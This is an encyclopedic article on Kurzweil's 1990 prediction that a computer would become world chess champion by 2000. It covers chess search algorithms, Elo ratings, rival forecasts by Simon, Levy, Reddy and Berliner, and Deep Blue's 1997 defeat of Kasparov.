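# Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would become world chess champion

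## Computer chess and forecasts of a machine champion before 1990

In 1990, the American inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil was best known for a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people and for electronic music synthesizers. That year, in his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion by 2000. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the strongest human player of the time.

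Researchers had been predicting when a computer would become world chess champion since the 1950s, decades before Kurzweil. Their early predictions were inaccurate. By the late 1980s, they based their forecasts mostly on how many moves ahead a machine could calculate and the rating it earned in play against people.

### How a chess program chooses a move

The chess machines of the 1980s relied on minimax search. A program using this method works through possible moves and replies, assumes each side picks its best option, and chooses its move accordingly. The idea comes from the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied it to chess in 1950.

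In a position where White has only two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each, the program plays out all four sequences. It scores the position at the end of each with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces and adds points for how well they are placed. If the scores, in pawns to White's advantage, are −2 and +3 after A, and 0 and +1 after B, Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should play B, even though the highest of the four scores comes after A.

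The program doesn't have to score every position in this tree. Once it has valued B at 0 and found a reply to A that scores −2, it can reject A without scoring Black's other reply, because the first reply already makes A worse than B. Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. It saves a great deal of computation and leads to the same move.

Real game trees have many more branches. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, their *Scientific American* article on the machine Deep Thought, put the number of moves in a typical position at about 38. Each further move by one side, called a ply, therefore multiplies the number of positions to examine by a branching factor of about 38. Two plies give 1,444 positions, four give about two million, and eight give more than four trillion. Pruning brings the effective branching factor down to about six because, as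 Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, alpha-beta pruning at its best leaves about the square root of the full count, and the square root of 38 is a little over six. Eight plies then require examining about 1.7 million positions, which a fast machine of 1990 could do in seconds.

The growth is still exponential, though. With a branching factor of six, a computer must be six times faster to search one ply deeper in the same time, and a thousandfold speed-up adds slightly less than four plies.

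A chess program has to stop searching at some depth, and it can misjudge a position because it hasn't searched the moves that follow. If it searches exactly eight plies and wins a knight on the eighth, it will count the knight as won even when the opponent can recapture on the next move. Programmers call this the horizon effect. They reduced it by following captures beyond the normal limit until the position settled down, but this doesn't help a program find a slow plan whose point emerges twenty moves later.

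### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number set so that the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the version that the US Chess Federation adopted, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When *d* is zero, the share is one half. With a lead of 200 points, it is just under 76 percent, or about seven and a half points from ten games. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less. Hsu and colleagues put the average tournament player at around 1500, and Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for the grandmaster title.

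Regan's thresholds use the rating scale of the international chess federation, FIDE. The US federation kept a separate scale, and the two had diverged. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy, a Scottish champion who became a leading figure in computer chess, put the gap at about 150 points. He said his international rating of 2360 to 2370 in 1978 would have been roughly 2510 in the United States. The gap affects comparisons between the machines and Kasparov, because the machines mostly earned their ratings in American tournaments, while writers tended to quote his international rating.

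Ratings also let programmers estimate how much stronger a program would become on a faster computer. In the 1970s they found that a program's rating rose almost linearly with search depth, by about 200 points for each additional ply. Computers were getting faster every year, so a forecaster who assumed this trend would continue could estimate when a program would become world champion.

### HiTech and Deep Thought

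Rival groups at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built the two strongest chess machines of the late 1980s. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, led the work on HiTech, which generated moves with 64 chips, one for each square of the board. It searched about 120,000 positions a second according to the Deep Thought team, or 175,000 according to Carnegie Mellon. In July 1988 it won the Pennsylvania state championship with 4.5 points out of 5. Berliner's *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988) gave its new US rating as 2405, the first time a computer had passed 2400.

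That September HiTech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker, a former US champion, 3.5–0.5. Berliner acknowledged in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* that Denker was no longer as active as in his best years, and his rating of 2410 was almost the same as the machine's. HiTech had done much worse against really strong opponents, scoring one point out of eight against players in the American top fifty since August 1987.

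Graduate students built Deep Thought without an official sponsor, at first using parts scrounged from other projects. Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed a single chip that did the job of HiTech's 64 chips, and did it faster. By August 1988 the machine was searching 750,000 positions a second, enough to look about ten plies ahead in the roughly three minutes available for each move in a tournament game. It also extended the search along any line in which one side had only a single good reply, so it sometimes calculated forced sequences far beyond its normal depth.

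In November 1988, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought defeated grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first place with another grandmaster, Tony Miles. In May 1989 it won all five of its games at the world computer championship in Edmonton, according to Game-AI Forum's *6th World Computer Chess Championship*. By mid-1990 Hsu and colleagues had reported that it had a US rating of 2552 and had scored 50 percent in ten games against grandmasters and 86 percent in fourteen games against International Masters, the rank below grandmaster.

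Kasparov played Deep Thought in New York on October 22, 1989, and won both games, in 52 and 37 moves, although the team had brought an experimental six-processor version that could search more than two million positions a second. Kasparov had studied fifty of the machine's games beforehand, and Keene, in *Deep end*, his chess column in *The Spectator*, described both wins as academic demonstrations. In the first game, Deep Thought still evaluated the position as level at a point where Keene considered the machine strategically lost.

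Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) gave Deep Thought's rating as 2551 and the champion's as 2795. That gap implies an expected score of about 20 percent for the machine, but the first rating is on the American scale and the second is on the international one. Adding Levy's 150 points to the gap lowers the expected score to about 9 percent. Deep Thought was therefore probably further below the champion in 1989 than the published ratings suggest, though its even score against grandmasters is a reason not to lower the estimate of its strength too far.

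### "Within ten years"

In the best-known early forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would hold the world chess title within ten years, provided that the rules allowed it to compete. Simon delivered the forecast in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America on November 14, 1957, and the text appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) quotes the forecast. It was one of four predictions with the same deadline, including one that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

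At the time, nobody had reported a program that could play a complete game. Berliner had read the articles on Simon and Newell's own chess program. In a passage on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he later recalled that he laughed at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. When the ten years ran out, the best program was MacHack-VI, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rated about 1440, slightly below an average tournament player.

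Simon never conceded much about the four predictions. In an email exchange after Deep Blue's win (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is hard to accept given the stated deadline, since the chess prediction took about four times as long as promised to come true. He was right about the direction but badly wrong about the date, which a forecast of this kind is meant to provide.

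### Levy's bet

The next famous forecast led to a bet. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, Levy beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. By Levy's account in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), he offered to bet £500 that it would not, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was then earning £895 a year. Two more researchers joined later, Michie raised his stake, and the total reached £1,250.

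Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the decade, 3.5 to 1.5. He avoided short tactical tricks and made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program's search to reach. In the one game he lost, he had deliberately tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen. McCarthy paid and wrote that he did not mind much, because he had expected to win with an intelligent program, but the progress had come from brute-force search.

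Levy then won a second, five-year bet by beating Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer. He also offered a standing prize for the first program to defeat him. Deep Thought won the prize in December 1989 by beating him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

### Trend lines and expert opinion

By the 1980s forecasters had two decades of ratings to work from, but they still disagreed. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) recounts a panel at a 1984 computing conference in San Francisco on when a computer would be the unassailed expert at chess. Monty Newborn, who organized the main computer tournaments, said five years. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, said around the end of the century. Marsland said never, or not until someone knew the limits of human skill.

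Levy addressed the question in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). That year, he plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to arrive at a date of 1994. Berliner made a similar projection in 1988 and arrived at 1998. Kurzweil's book later included this projection, crediting Berliner, alongside its own forecast of "by 2000".

The best evidence of what specialists believed just before that book appeared is a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 Edmonton championship. They were asked in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn printed the answers in *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), and Jay Whitley summarized them in a newsgroup discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). The mean was 2005 and the median, by Whitley's reading,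 about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Hyatt said 2000, and David Cahlander said "never". The mean leaves out answers like Cahlander's, which makes the group look a little more optimistic than it was. The question also did not specify a match or a single game, though Hyatt, a participant, believed everyone had a match in mind.

Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than the date implied by his trend line. He apparently doubted that the trend would continue up to championship level, understandably given how he had beaten the machines himself. Kurzweil's forecast of "by 2000" was near the middle of this group. Although bold to the general public, it was fairly ordinary among people who built chess computers.

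Deep Thought's success led some people to predict an earlier date. In a June 1989 note, McCarthy thought it plausible that known techniques and better hardware would beat the champion under normal match conditions within ten years. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) reported Berliner as predicting that computers would outplay the champion within four years, though he had published a forecast of 1998 only months before. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quoted Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery as also predicting four years, even though Kasparov had just won in New York.

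The Deep Thought team gave the most aggressive date. Three of its members had moved to IBM, where they were designing a successor to search more than a billion positions a second. Hsu and colleagues explained their reasoning in a 1990 article, and it can be retraced with the figures above. At a branching factor of six, a speed-up of somewhat more than a thousandfold adds about four plies, for a total of 14 or 15. At 200 points per ply, that raises Deep Thought's rating from about 2600 to about 3400. They put this 500 points above Kasparov's record rating, a lead that corresponds to a score of about 95 percent under the Elo formula. With other improvements, they wrote, the machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

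The weak step is the assumption that each extra ply of search would keep adding 200 rating points. Programmers had measured that gain on machines far below the champion's level, and it was not guaranteed to continue. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had written a competing program, made this objection in the conference panel *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). He argued that it was still easy to set up positions that a program did not understand at all, and that making the program a thousand times faster would not help. He expected the existing methods to fall short in a match against the champion for a long time.

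Kasparov agreed with the sceptics, but his record as a forecaster was poor. When asked at a Paris press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he said, "No way." That September HiTech beat one grandmaster, Denker, and in November Deep Thought beat another, Larsen. By 1990 Kasparov had narrowed his claim. He told the Deep Thought team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", referring to Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion.

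No machine had become champion by the end of 1992. In March 1993 Hyatt wrote in the newsgroup that he doubted the IBM machine, by then called Deep Blue, would reach 14 plies. Programs still could not judge something as simple as whether an isolated passed pawn would prove strong or weak. He withdrew his estimate of 2000 and suggested 2010 to 2020 instead.

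## How the 1990 book arrived at 1998 and 2000

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) discusses chess in three places. Chapter 4 explains how a computer can play well by a very simple method. Chapter 10 gives three estimates of when a computer would win the world championship (pages 407 to 409). The third place is a timeline at the back of the book. *Chronology*, a web copy of the timeline with a 1996 copyright date, lists three developments for 2000, the last of which is "The world chess champion is a computer."

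Of the two dates usually attached to the forecast, Kurzweil credited 1998 to Berliner and gave 2000 as his "own guess". He also warned that predictions of this kind had "not fared well". His timeline includes an example, Simon and Newell's forecast, under 1958.

### Why Kurzweil expected search to be enough

All three estimates assume that a computer could become champion mainly by searching deeper, without understanding chess the way people do. Kurzweil argued for this in chapter 4 and again in a column for *Library Journal*. The column, *A Formula for Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), describes minimax search as a program named Pick Best Move. The program is recursive, meaning that it judges each legal move by running itself again from the opponent's side, then again for its own answer, and so on.

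If the program followed every line to the end of the game, it would play perfect chess, but Kurzweil calculated that its first move would take about 40 billion years. That figure follows from eight choices at each of 30 successive moves. These make about 1.2 × 10²⁷ sequences, and a machine checking a billion a second would need 39 billion years to check them all.

A real program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Kurzweil thought a crude estimate would do, such as counting ten points for a queen and five for a rook. The search makes up for some of what this count misses. Counting pieces doesn't show that a knight is badly placed, but if the bad placement will lose a pawn within eight plies, an eight-ply search finds that loss. A deeper search finds more such losses.

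He didn't think this would work for every game. He divided problems into three levels. A computer can analyze a first-level problem, such as tic-tac-toe, completely. Complete analysis is out of reach for second-level problems, such as chess, but a limited search with a simple evaluation can match most people and sometimes everyone. He put the board game Go at the third level because it takes a very long sequence of moves to make meaningful progress. A search of any practical length stops at positions that are too hard to judge by simple counting. He thought faster hardware would not be enough for Go. The program would also need to recognize patterns learned from earlier examples, and he suggested using neural nets, programs loosely modeled on the brain's neurons, for this.

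Simson Garfinkel, who reviewed the book for The Christian Science Monitor in October 1990, thought Kurzweil had overlooked the main difference between how people and computers solve problems. His review, *Trying to Make Computers More Like Humans*, begins with Deep Thought evaluating more than 150 million positions before each move. Garfinkel then told a story about Richard Réti, one of the great players of the early twentieth century. Asked how many moves he looked ahead, Réti replied, "One", and added, "The right one." Garfinkel saw the book's omission of this story as a symptom of its key failing. He also complained that Kurzweil mostly asserted that intelligent programs worked without showing how.

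Kurzweil and Garfinkel didn't disagree much about the facts. Kurzweil had named the speed to carry out "extensive recursive search" as an advantage of computers over brains, in a sentence that Garfinkel quoted as an example of jargon. In the 1992 column, Kurzweil wrote that people playing chess make little use of recursion and rely on patterns they remember, using "a level 3 technique to solve a level 2 problem." A computer could then reach the same standard by a different method. He left open whether that would make it intelligent, writing that if such a simple formula played excellent chess, either it was a formula for some forms of intelligence or chess was not an intelligent game.

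Garfinkel's objection is a good argument against calling a chess computer intelligent, but it bears on when a computer would become champion only if beating the best player also requires something like Réti's judgment. Berliner thought it partly did. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, the article that gave his projection of 1998, he expected the very best players to keep finding weaknesses in the machines until programmers had fixed most of the gaps in the machines' chess knowledge. When Kurzweil placed chess at the second level, he was therefore making a prediction about championship play, which no machine had yet reached.

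### The look-ahead calculation

In his own calculation, Kurzweil assumed that searching one move further ahead (a move by one side, or one ply) takes about eight times as much computation. A computer must therefore double in speed three times to add each move. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that takes four and a half years.

He also needed to know how many more moves a machine would have to see to beat the champion. He put the gap at somewhere between 2 and 12. For a gap of *m* moves, the wait in years is

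T = 1.5 × log₂(8^m) = 4.5m

This gives 9 years for two moves and 54 years for twelve. Counted from 1989, the range runs from 1998 to 2043.

A range of 45 years is too wide to be a useful forecast. At the short end, the machine has to become 64 times faster, and at the long end about 69 billion times faster. Kurzweil expected the true date to fall near the short end because of parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Chess suits this approach fairly well, since different processors can examine different moves. If 64 processors divided the work perfectly, they would add two moves of look-ahead without waiting for faster chips. In practice the gain is smaller, because parallel processors examine many positions that a single processor would have skipped through alpha-beta pruning.

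Parallel processing alone would not close a gap at the long end of the range. Kurzweil's timeline includes the Connection Machine, a 1988 computer that could perform 65,536 calculations at once. A speed-up of that size, with no losses, would gain a little over five moves and save 24 years. If the gap were twelve moves, the computer champion would still be 30 years away. His optimism therefore depended on the gap being small to begin with, and he had no direct way to measure it.

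The other two inputs matter less, but they can still shift the short end by a few years. Eight was probably a little high for the factor by which each extra move multiplies the computation. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Deep Thought searched 150 million positions to look slightly more than five moves ahead for each player, which works out to a factor of about six per move. With a factor of six, two more moves take just under eight years, and the short end falls in late 1996. On the other hand, Kurzweil wrote in his timeline that computing power for a given cost had doubled every 18 to 24 months. With a factor of eight and a doubling time of 24 months, two more moves take twelve years, and the short end falls in 2001.

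He also forecast much faster hardware progress in his timeline. In the entry for 2000, just before the chess prediction, he expected computers to be several thousand times more powerful than a decade earlier, thanks to three-dimensional chips and smaller components. Doubling every 18 months would produce only about a hundredfold improvement in ten years. At his factor of eight per move, a four-thousandfold improvement would be worth four moves, so on that assumption a computer could become champion by 2000 even if the gap were twice his minimum.

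### Reddy's estimate

Kurzweil also reported an earlier date from Raj Reddy, the founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy had discussed the main challenges in AI in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988). His estimate assumed that a machine would need to search 12 to 14 moves ahead, with an effective branching factor of 5. He concluded that 16 million positions a second would be enough and that a machine could reach this speed in the early 1990s.

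The speed and the search depth are consistent. With a branching factor of 5, a 12-ply search covers about 244 million positions, and a 14-ply search about 6.1 billion. At 16 million positions a second, these searches take 15 seconds and a little over six minutes, respectively. In the roughly three minutes available for a tournament move, the machine would search about 2.9 billion positions, which corresponds to 13 or 14 plies.

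This assumption about how much computation each extra ply requires is much more optimistic than Kurzweil's. At his factor of eight per ply, a search of the same 2.9 billion positions would reach only between 10 and 11 plies, hardly deeper than Deep Thought already searched.

Reddy's date is harder to justify if chess machines improve only at the general rate of computer hardware. HiTech examined at most about 175,000 positions a second in 1988. To reach 16 million, it would have to become 91 times faster. That is six and a half doublings, which at 18 months each would take nearly ten years, until 1998. Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second in August 1988, would need a 21-fold speed-up and would get there in early 1995. Even the experimental six-processor version that lost to Kasparov in October 1989, at two million positions a second, would have taken until the spring of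 1994.

However, chess machines were improving faster than the general rate. Hsu had designed his own chess chip, and his team planned to use many such chips together. If better special-purpose hardware could make a machine eight times faster in a year or two, the early 1990s were a reasonable date for 16 million positions a second. The assumption that this speed would make a champion was doubtful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, more than ten times Reddy's figure.

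### Berliner's rating extrapolation

Berliner assumed that the ratings of the best chess programs would keep rising at the same rate, so he did not need to estimate how deep a machine must search. His article started with MacHack-VI, rated about 1440 in 1966–67, and ended with HiTech, rated 2405 in July 1988. That is a gain of 965 points in about 22 years, or roughly 45 points a year. He noted that other analysts had arrived at the same figure. If the rate continued, a computer would be world champion by 1998.

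Kurzweil repeated this projection in the book, comparing the machines' rise of 45 points a year with a best human rating that stayed flat. If the machine is rated *M* and the champion *H*, the machine catches up after (*H* − *M*)/45 years. Starting from HiTech's 2405, ten years of progress lead to 2855, so a date of 1998 implies a champion rated about 2855.

The predicted year depends on the ratings used. Kasparov's international rating was about 2800, but the machines were rated on the American scale, which Levy had estimated to be about 150 points higher. On that scale Kasparov would be rated about 2950. The table shows when a machine would catch up in each case if machines gained 45 points a year.

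| Starting point | Rating | Date if champion is at 2800 | Date if champion is at 2950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTech, July 1986 | 2359 | 1996 | 1999 |
| HiTech, July 1988 | 2405 | 1997 | 2000 |
| Deep Thought, mid-1990 | 2552 | 1996 | 1999 |

The choice of machine changes the projected date by only about a year, because all three ratings lie close to the same line, but the choice of rating scale changes it by more than three years. In his timeline, Kurzweil described the best computers as already competing at senior master level in 1986, which gives another possible starting point. That level begins at 2400, and HiTech didn't reach it until 1988. Starting from 2400 in 1986 would bring the projected date forward to 1995 for a champion rated 2800.

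A machine that caught up with the champion would only be evenly matched. After another year's gain of 45 points, its expected score would be about 56 percent, making it the favorite but far from certain to win. If the champion improved by five points a year, HiTech would need almost ten years to close a gap of 395 points, instead of just under nine.

The method's main risk is that it assumes steady progress. Berliner pointed out that ratings had risen unevenly. Early versions of Chess 4.x, the Northwestern University program, played at about 1600, and its rating jumped to about 1900 when it moved to a much faster computer. HiTech gained 68 points between October and December 1985, but only 46 between July 1986 and July 1988. At the slower pace of 23 points a year, HiTech would not have reached 2800 until 2005.

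Berliner attributed the slowdown partly to his team having lost about a year rebuilding the parts of HiTech that recognized patterns on the board. He also said its opponents had become more careful. Earlier players had thrown away winning positions by not taking the machine seriously. Now about a third of players refused to face computers at all, and most of the rest came well prepared. Better-prepared opponents were a more lasting problem than the rebuild, and a world champion preparing for a match would be the most difficult of them, as Kasparov had been for Deep Thought.

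Berliner's projection and Kurzweil's look-ahead calculation largely measure the same thing. Kurzweil calculated that a machine gains one ply every four and a half years. At 200 rating points per ply, that is 44 points a year, almost exactly Berliner's figure. The agreement is a sign that Kurzweil's inputs were realistic for the past, but it is weak evidence that the trend would continue, because both estimates would be wrong if hardware progress slowed or an additional ply became worth less against stronger players.

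After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) used the same two approaches to judge the forecasts of the previous two decades. He compared experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and the other from the yearly improvement in playing strength.

### From three estimates to the year 2000

Reddy's date was the early 1990s, Berliner's was 1998, and Kurzweil's calculation produced a range that began in 1998. None of the three estimates gives 2000 as its answer. A guess of 2000 is slightly later than the dates Kurzweil considered most likely, which fits his warning about earlier forecasts. Berliner's method also gives 2000 when the champion's rating is converted to the American scale, but this seems to be a coincidence.

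Retellings that give 1998 as Kurzweil's prediction are therefore wrong, though that date is consistent with his reasoning. He had calculated a wait of nine years for the smallest gap and expected the actual wait to be close to that. A reader could add nine years to 1989 and get 1998 without relying on Berliner. But Kurzweil chose 2000 in both the chess passage and the timeline. He was less definite about some other milestones. For a computer passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, he gave a fifty-year range, from 2020 to 2070.

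Kurzweil presented the forecast again in his September 1992 *Library Journal* column, before the result was known. He wrote that computers had been gaining 45 points a year with remarkable consistency, this time without mentioning Berliner. He put the best machines at about 2600, a level he said only a few dozen people exceeded, and the world champion at 2800. He predicted that a computer would win the championship in "a matter of a few years", but didn't name a year.

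His figures imply early 1997, because a gap of 200 points closes in about four and a half years at 45 points a year. That is a few months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and closer than either date in the book, but the accuracy is partly luck. If the machines' 2600 was an American rating, the gap was about 350 points and the same calculation gives the middle of 2000.

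## Deep Blue's 1997 win and whether it fulfilled the prediction

The IBM team missed its 1992 target. Its plan called for about a thousand chess processors, too many for three people to get working in time. For several years the team competed with an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which had at most 24 processors. The finished machine, Deep Blue, lost a match to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997, more than two and a half years before 2000 began.

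### How Deep Blue worked

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes the 1997 version as an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, about three times as many as the whole of Deep Thought in 1988.

Deep Blue's search ran in three layers. One processor searched the first few moves from the current position and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. These searched a few plies further and passed their own resulting positions to the chess chips, which searched the last few plies and scored the results. The machine searched about 100 million positions a second in tactical positions and almost 200 million, the figure most accounts give, in quiet ones. During the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million a second in searches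 longer than a minute.

Deep Blue searched some lines deeper than others. After Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who calculated much deeper than the machine, the designers concluded that strong players see further along important lines than any uniform search can. So they had Deep Blue search deeper after forcing moves such as checks and threats. Doing this after every forcing move would have made the search practically endless, so the program gave a line credit for each forcing move and forced reply, and extended the line only once it had built up enough credit. These extensions reduced the ordinary search depth by about two plies, but in three minutes Deep Blue still covered all lines to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

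Each chip scored positions in two stages. A fast evaluation added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on. When that approximation wasn't good enough, a slower evaluation scanned the board column by column to assess features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. The 1997 chip recognized more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 the year before. Because the chip evaluated features in hardware, extra ones did not slow it down, but the designers could not add a new one without making a new chip.

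The team gave Deep Blue a book of opening moves prepared with grandmasters. If a game left the book early, the program used statistics from a database of grandmaster games to find reasonable moves.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The 1996 version of Deep Blue had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. Its final chips arrived only in January, and the full machine played just six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov in Philadelphia. Deep Blue won the first game, and the score was 2–2 after four. Kasparov then won the last two games and the match, 4–2.

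Campbell and colleagues decided afterward that the search was good enough. They more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of their time on the evaluation function. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0, became their consultant. Several of the new features addressed weaknesses exposed in the games against Kasparov and test games against Benjamin.

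The rematch took place in Manhattan from May 3 to May 11, 1997, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts it game by game. Kasparov won the first game easily and said the computer had played as he expected. He planned to keep exploiting its lack of long-term strategy by building up slowly behind his pawns, where the machine would detect no immediate threat.

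In the second game, pawns had closed the position by move 16, which usually favors the human player, but Deep Blue kept playing good moves. Kasparov offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it and lose its advantage, but it continued its attack and he resigned. The next day, people following the match on the internet showed that he could have drawn.

Games three, four and five were draws, which left the score level. In the last game, Kasparov chose an opening he had not used since 1982 and played a move out of order on his seventh turn. He resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move, less than an hour into the game, and lost the match 3.5–2.5.

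Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine in game two and demanded printouts of its analysis. IBM refused during the match. Benjamin later explained that nobody would expect a human player to reveal mid-match which variations he had considered. By Hoekenga's account, IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match, but Kasparov complained that they listed the lines the computer had examined without explaining its choices. He later called the atmosphere of the match hostile.

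Hoekenga found no real evidence of human help. A simpler explanation is that the designers had set out to write evaluation terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and had partly removed the weaknesses Kasparov was trying to exploit. He also had few relevant games to study, unlike in 1989, because the 1997 machine was new and only a reduced version had played preparatory matches.

### How well the book's reasoning held up

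Deep Thought searched roughly a million positions a second in 1989, and Deep Blue searched 200 million, a 200-fold increase. At Kurzweil's factor of eight per ply, that increase adds about 2.5 moves of look-ahead, or 2.3 using the match average of 126 million. By this measure, Kurzweil was right to expect a gap close to his minimum of two moves.

His factor of eight was also fairly accurate. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. It reached 12.2 plies, so each ply multiplied the work by about seven, although the total includes the extra positions searched along forcing lines.

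The machine's speed grew faster than Kurzweil's doubling rate implied. Doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 40 in eight years, and a 200-fold increase would have taken eleven and a half years, until late 2000. Parallel processing made up the difference. A Deep Blue chip was only about six times as fast as a Deep Thought chip, far less than the general trend would suggest, but Deep Blue had 480 chips, while Deep Thought usually ran two. At full speed, the 480 chips would have searched about a billion positions a second, the team's goal in 1990. In practice they averaged about an eighth of that. This loss of efficiency did not spoil Kurzweil's forecast, which had counted on parallel processing.

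Kurzweil was less accurate about evaluation. Deep Blue's evaluation function had 8,000 features, whereas he had thought a crude piece count would be enough. Its speed roughly doubled between the two matches, which adds only a third of a ply at his factor of eight per ply, yet its score rose from two points to three and a half. Six games is a small sample, and Kasparov played badly at the end of the second match. Still, Deep Blue's designers thought the evaluation function was the part that needed work. Hsu later reported that a single chip, slowed down five- to tenfold, had beaten commercial programs 10–0, and he credited the evaluation function for that result as well.

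Berliner had thought that machines needed more chess knowledge to beat the very best players, and on this point he was closer to the truth. Deep search was clearly necessary, but nobody has shown that a program that evaluated positions only by counting pieces would have beaten Kasparov, even at Deep Blue's speed.

### Beating the champion in a match

In 1997, within Kurzweil's deadline, Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. Its team received the Fredkin Prize, which had been offered for that achievement. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether beating the champion in such a match counts as becoming world champion.

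The result is much weaker evidence of which player was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. A player rated 100 points lower would win about one match in ten. Deep Blue's score corresponds to a rating almost 60 points above Kasparov's, but with only six games the margin of error is around 200 points in either direction.

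Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not rank it first. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, went further in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), writing that he was "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov had been the much stronger player and had lost his nerve. While preparing for his own match against a computer, Kramnik went through the 1997 games and was shocked that Fritz, a commercial program running on his laptop, usually chose the same moves as Deep Blue and slightly better ones in positional decisions.

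A rematch might have settled the question. ArtsJournal's *The Brain's Last Stand?* quotes a press report that Kasparov demanded one and IBM refused. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010), Kasparov wrote that IBM shut the project down soon after the match. A participant in the 1993 newsgroup discussion recorded by Phelps and Whitley had expected the champion to be the one to refuse, predicting that there would never be a match because no champion would agree to one after losing a single game to a machine.

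### Holding the title

In Kurzweil's timeline, a computer is world champion in 2000. Taken literally, this prediction has never come true. The 1997 match was not for the title. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, called it an exhibition match, and Kasparov remained champion afterward.

Kasparov held only one of two world titles in 1997. He had broken with FIDE in 1993 to play his championship match outside the federation, and from then on FIDE recognized its own champion, who in 1997 was Karpov. Few people doubted that Kasparov was the stronger player, so the split matters little if the prediction was about beating the best human, but it matters more if the prediction was about holding the title, because a machine would have had to win both titles to be the undisputed champion.

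Neither title was open to a computer, and specialists knew this before the match. Hyatt wrote in 1993 that the question in the 1989 survey of experts had avoided the phrase "become the world champion" because FIDE would not sanction such a match. He had in mind a match of about 20 games, more than three times as long as the one Deep Blue won. If Kurzweil meant the official title, his forecast required a rule change that he never discussed. His calculations covered only playing strength, so it is more reasonable to read the timeline entry as predicting a machine that could beat the champion.

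### Being reliably stronger than any human

Both extrapolations in the book were about playing strength. A machine that kept gaining 45 points a year should soon have been too strong for human players, but that took longer. After 1997 the leading players faced commercial programs, which ran on much slower hardware than Deep Blue.

| Date | Human player | Machine | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
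| February 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 |
| October 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 0.5–5.5 |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

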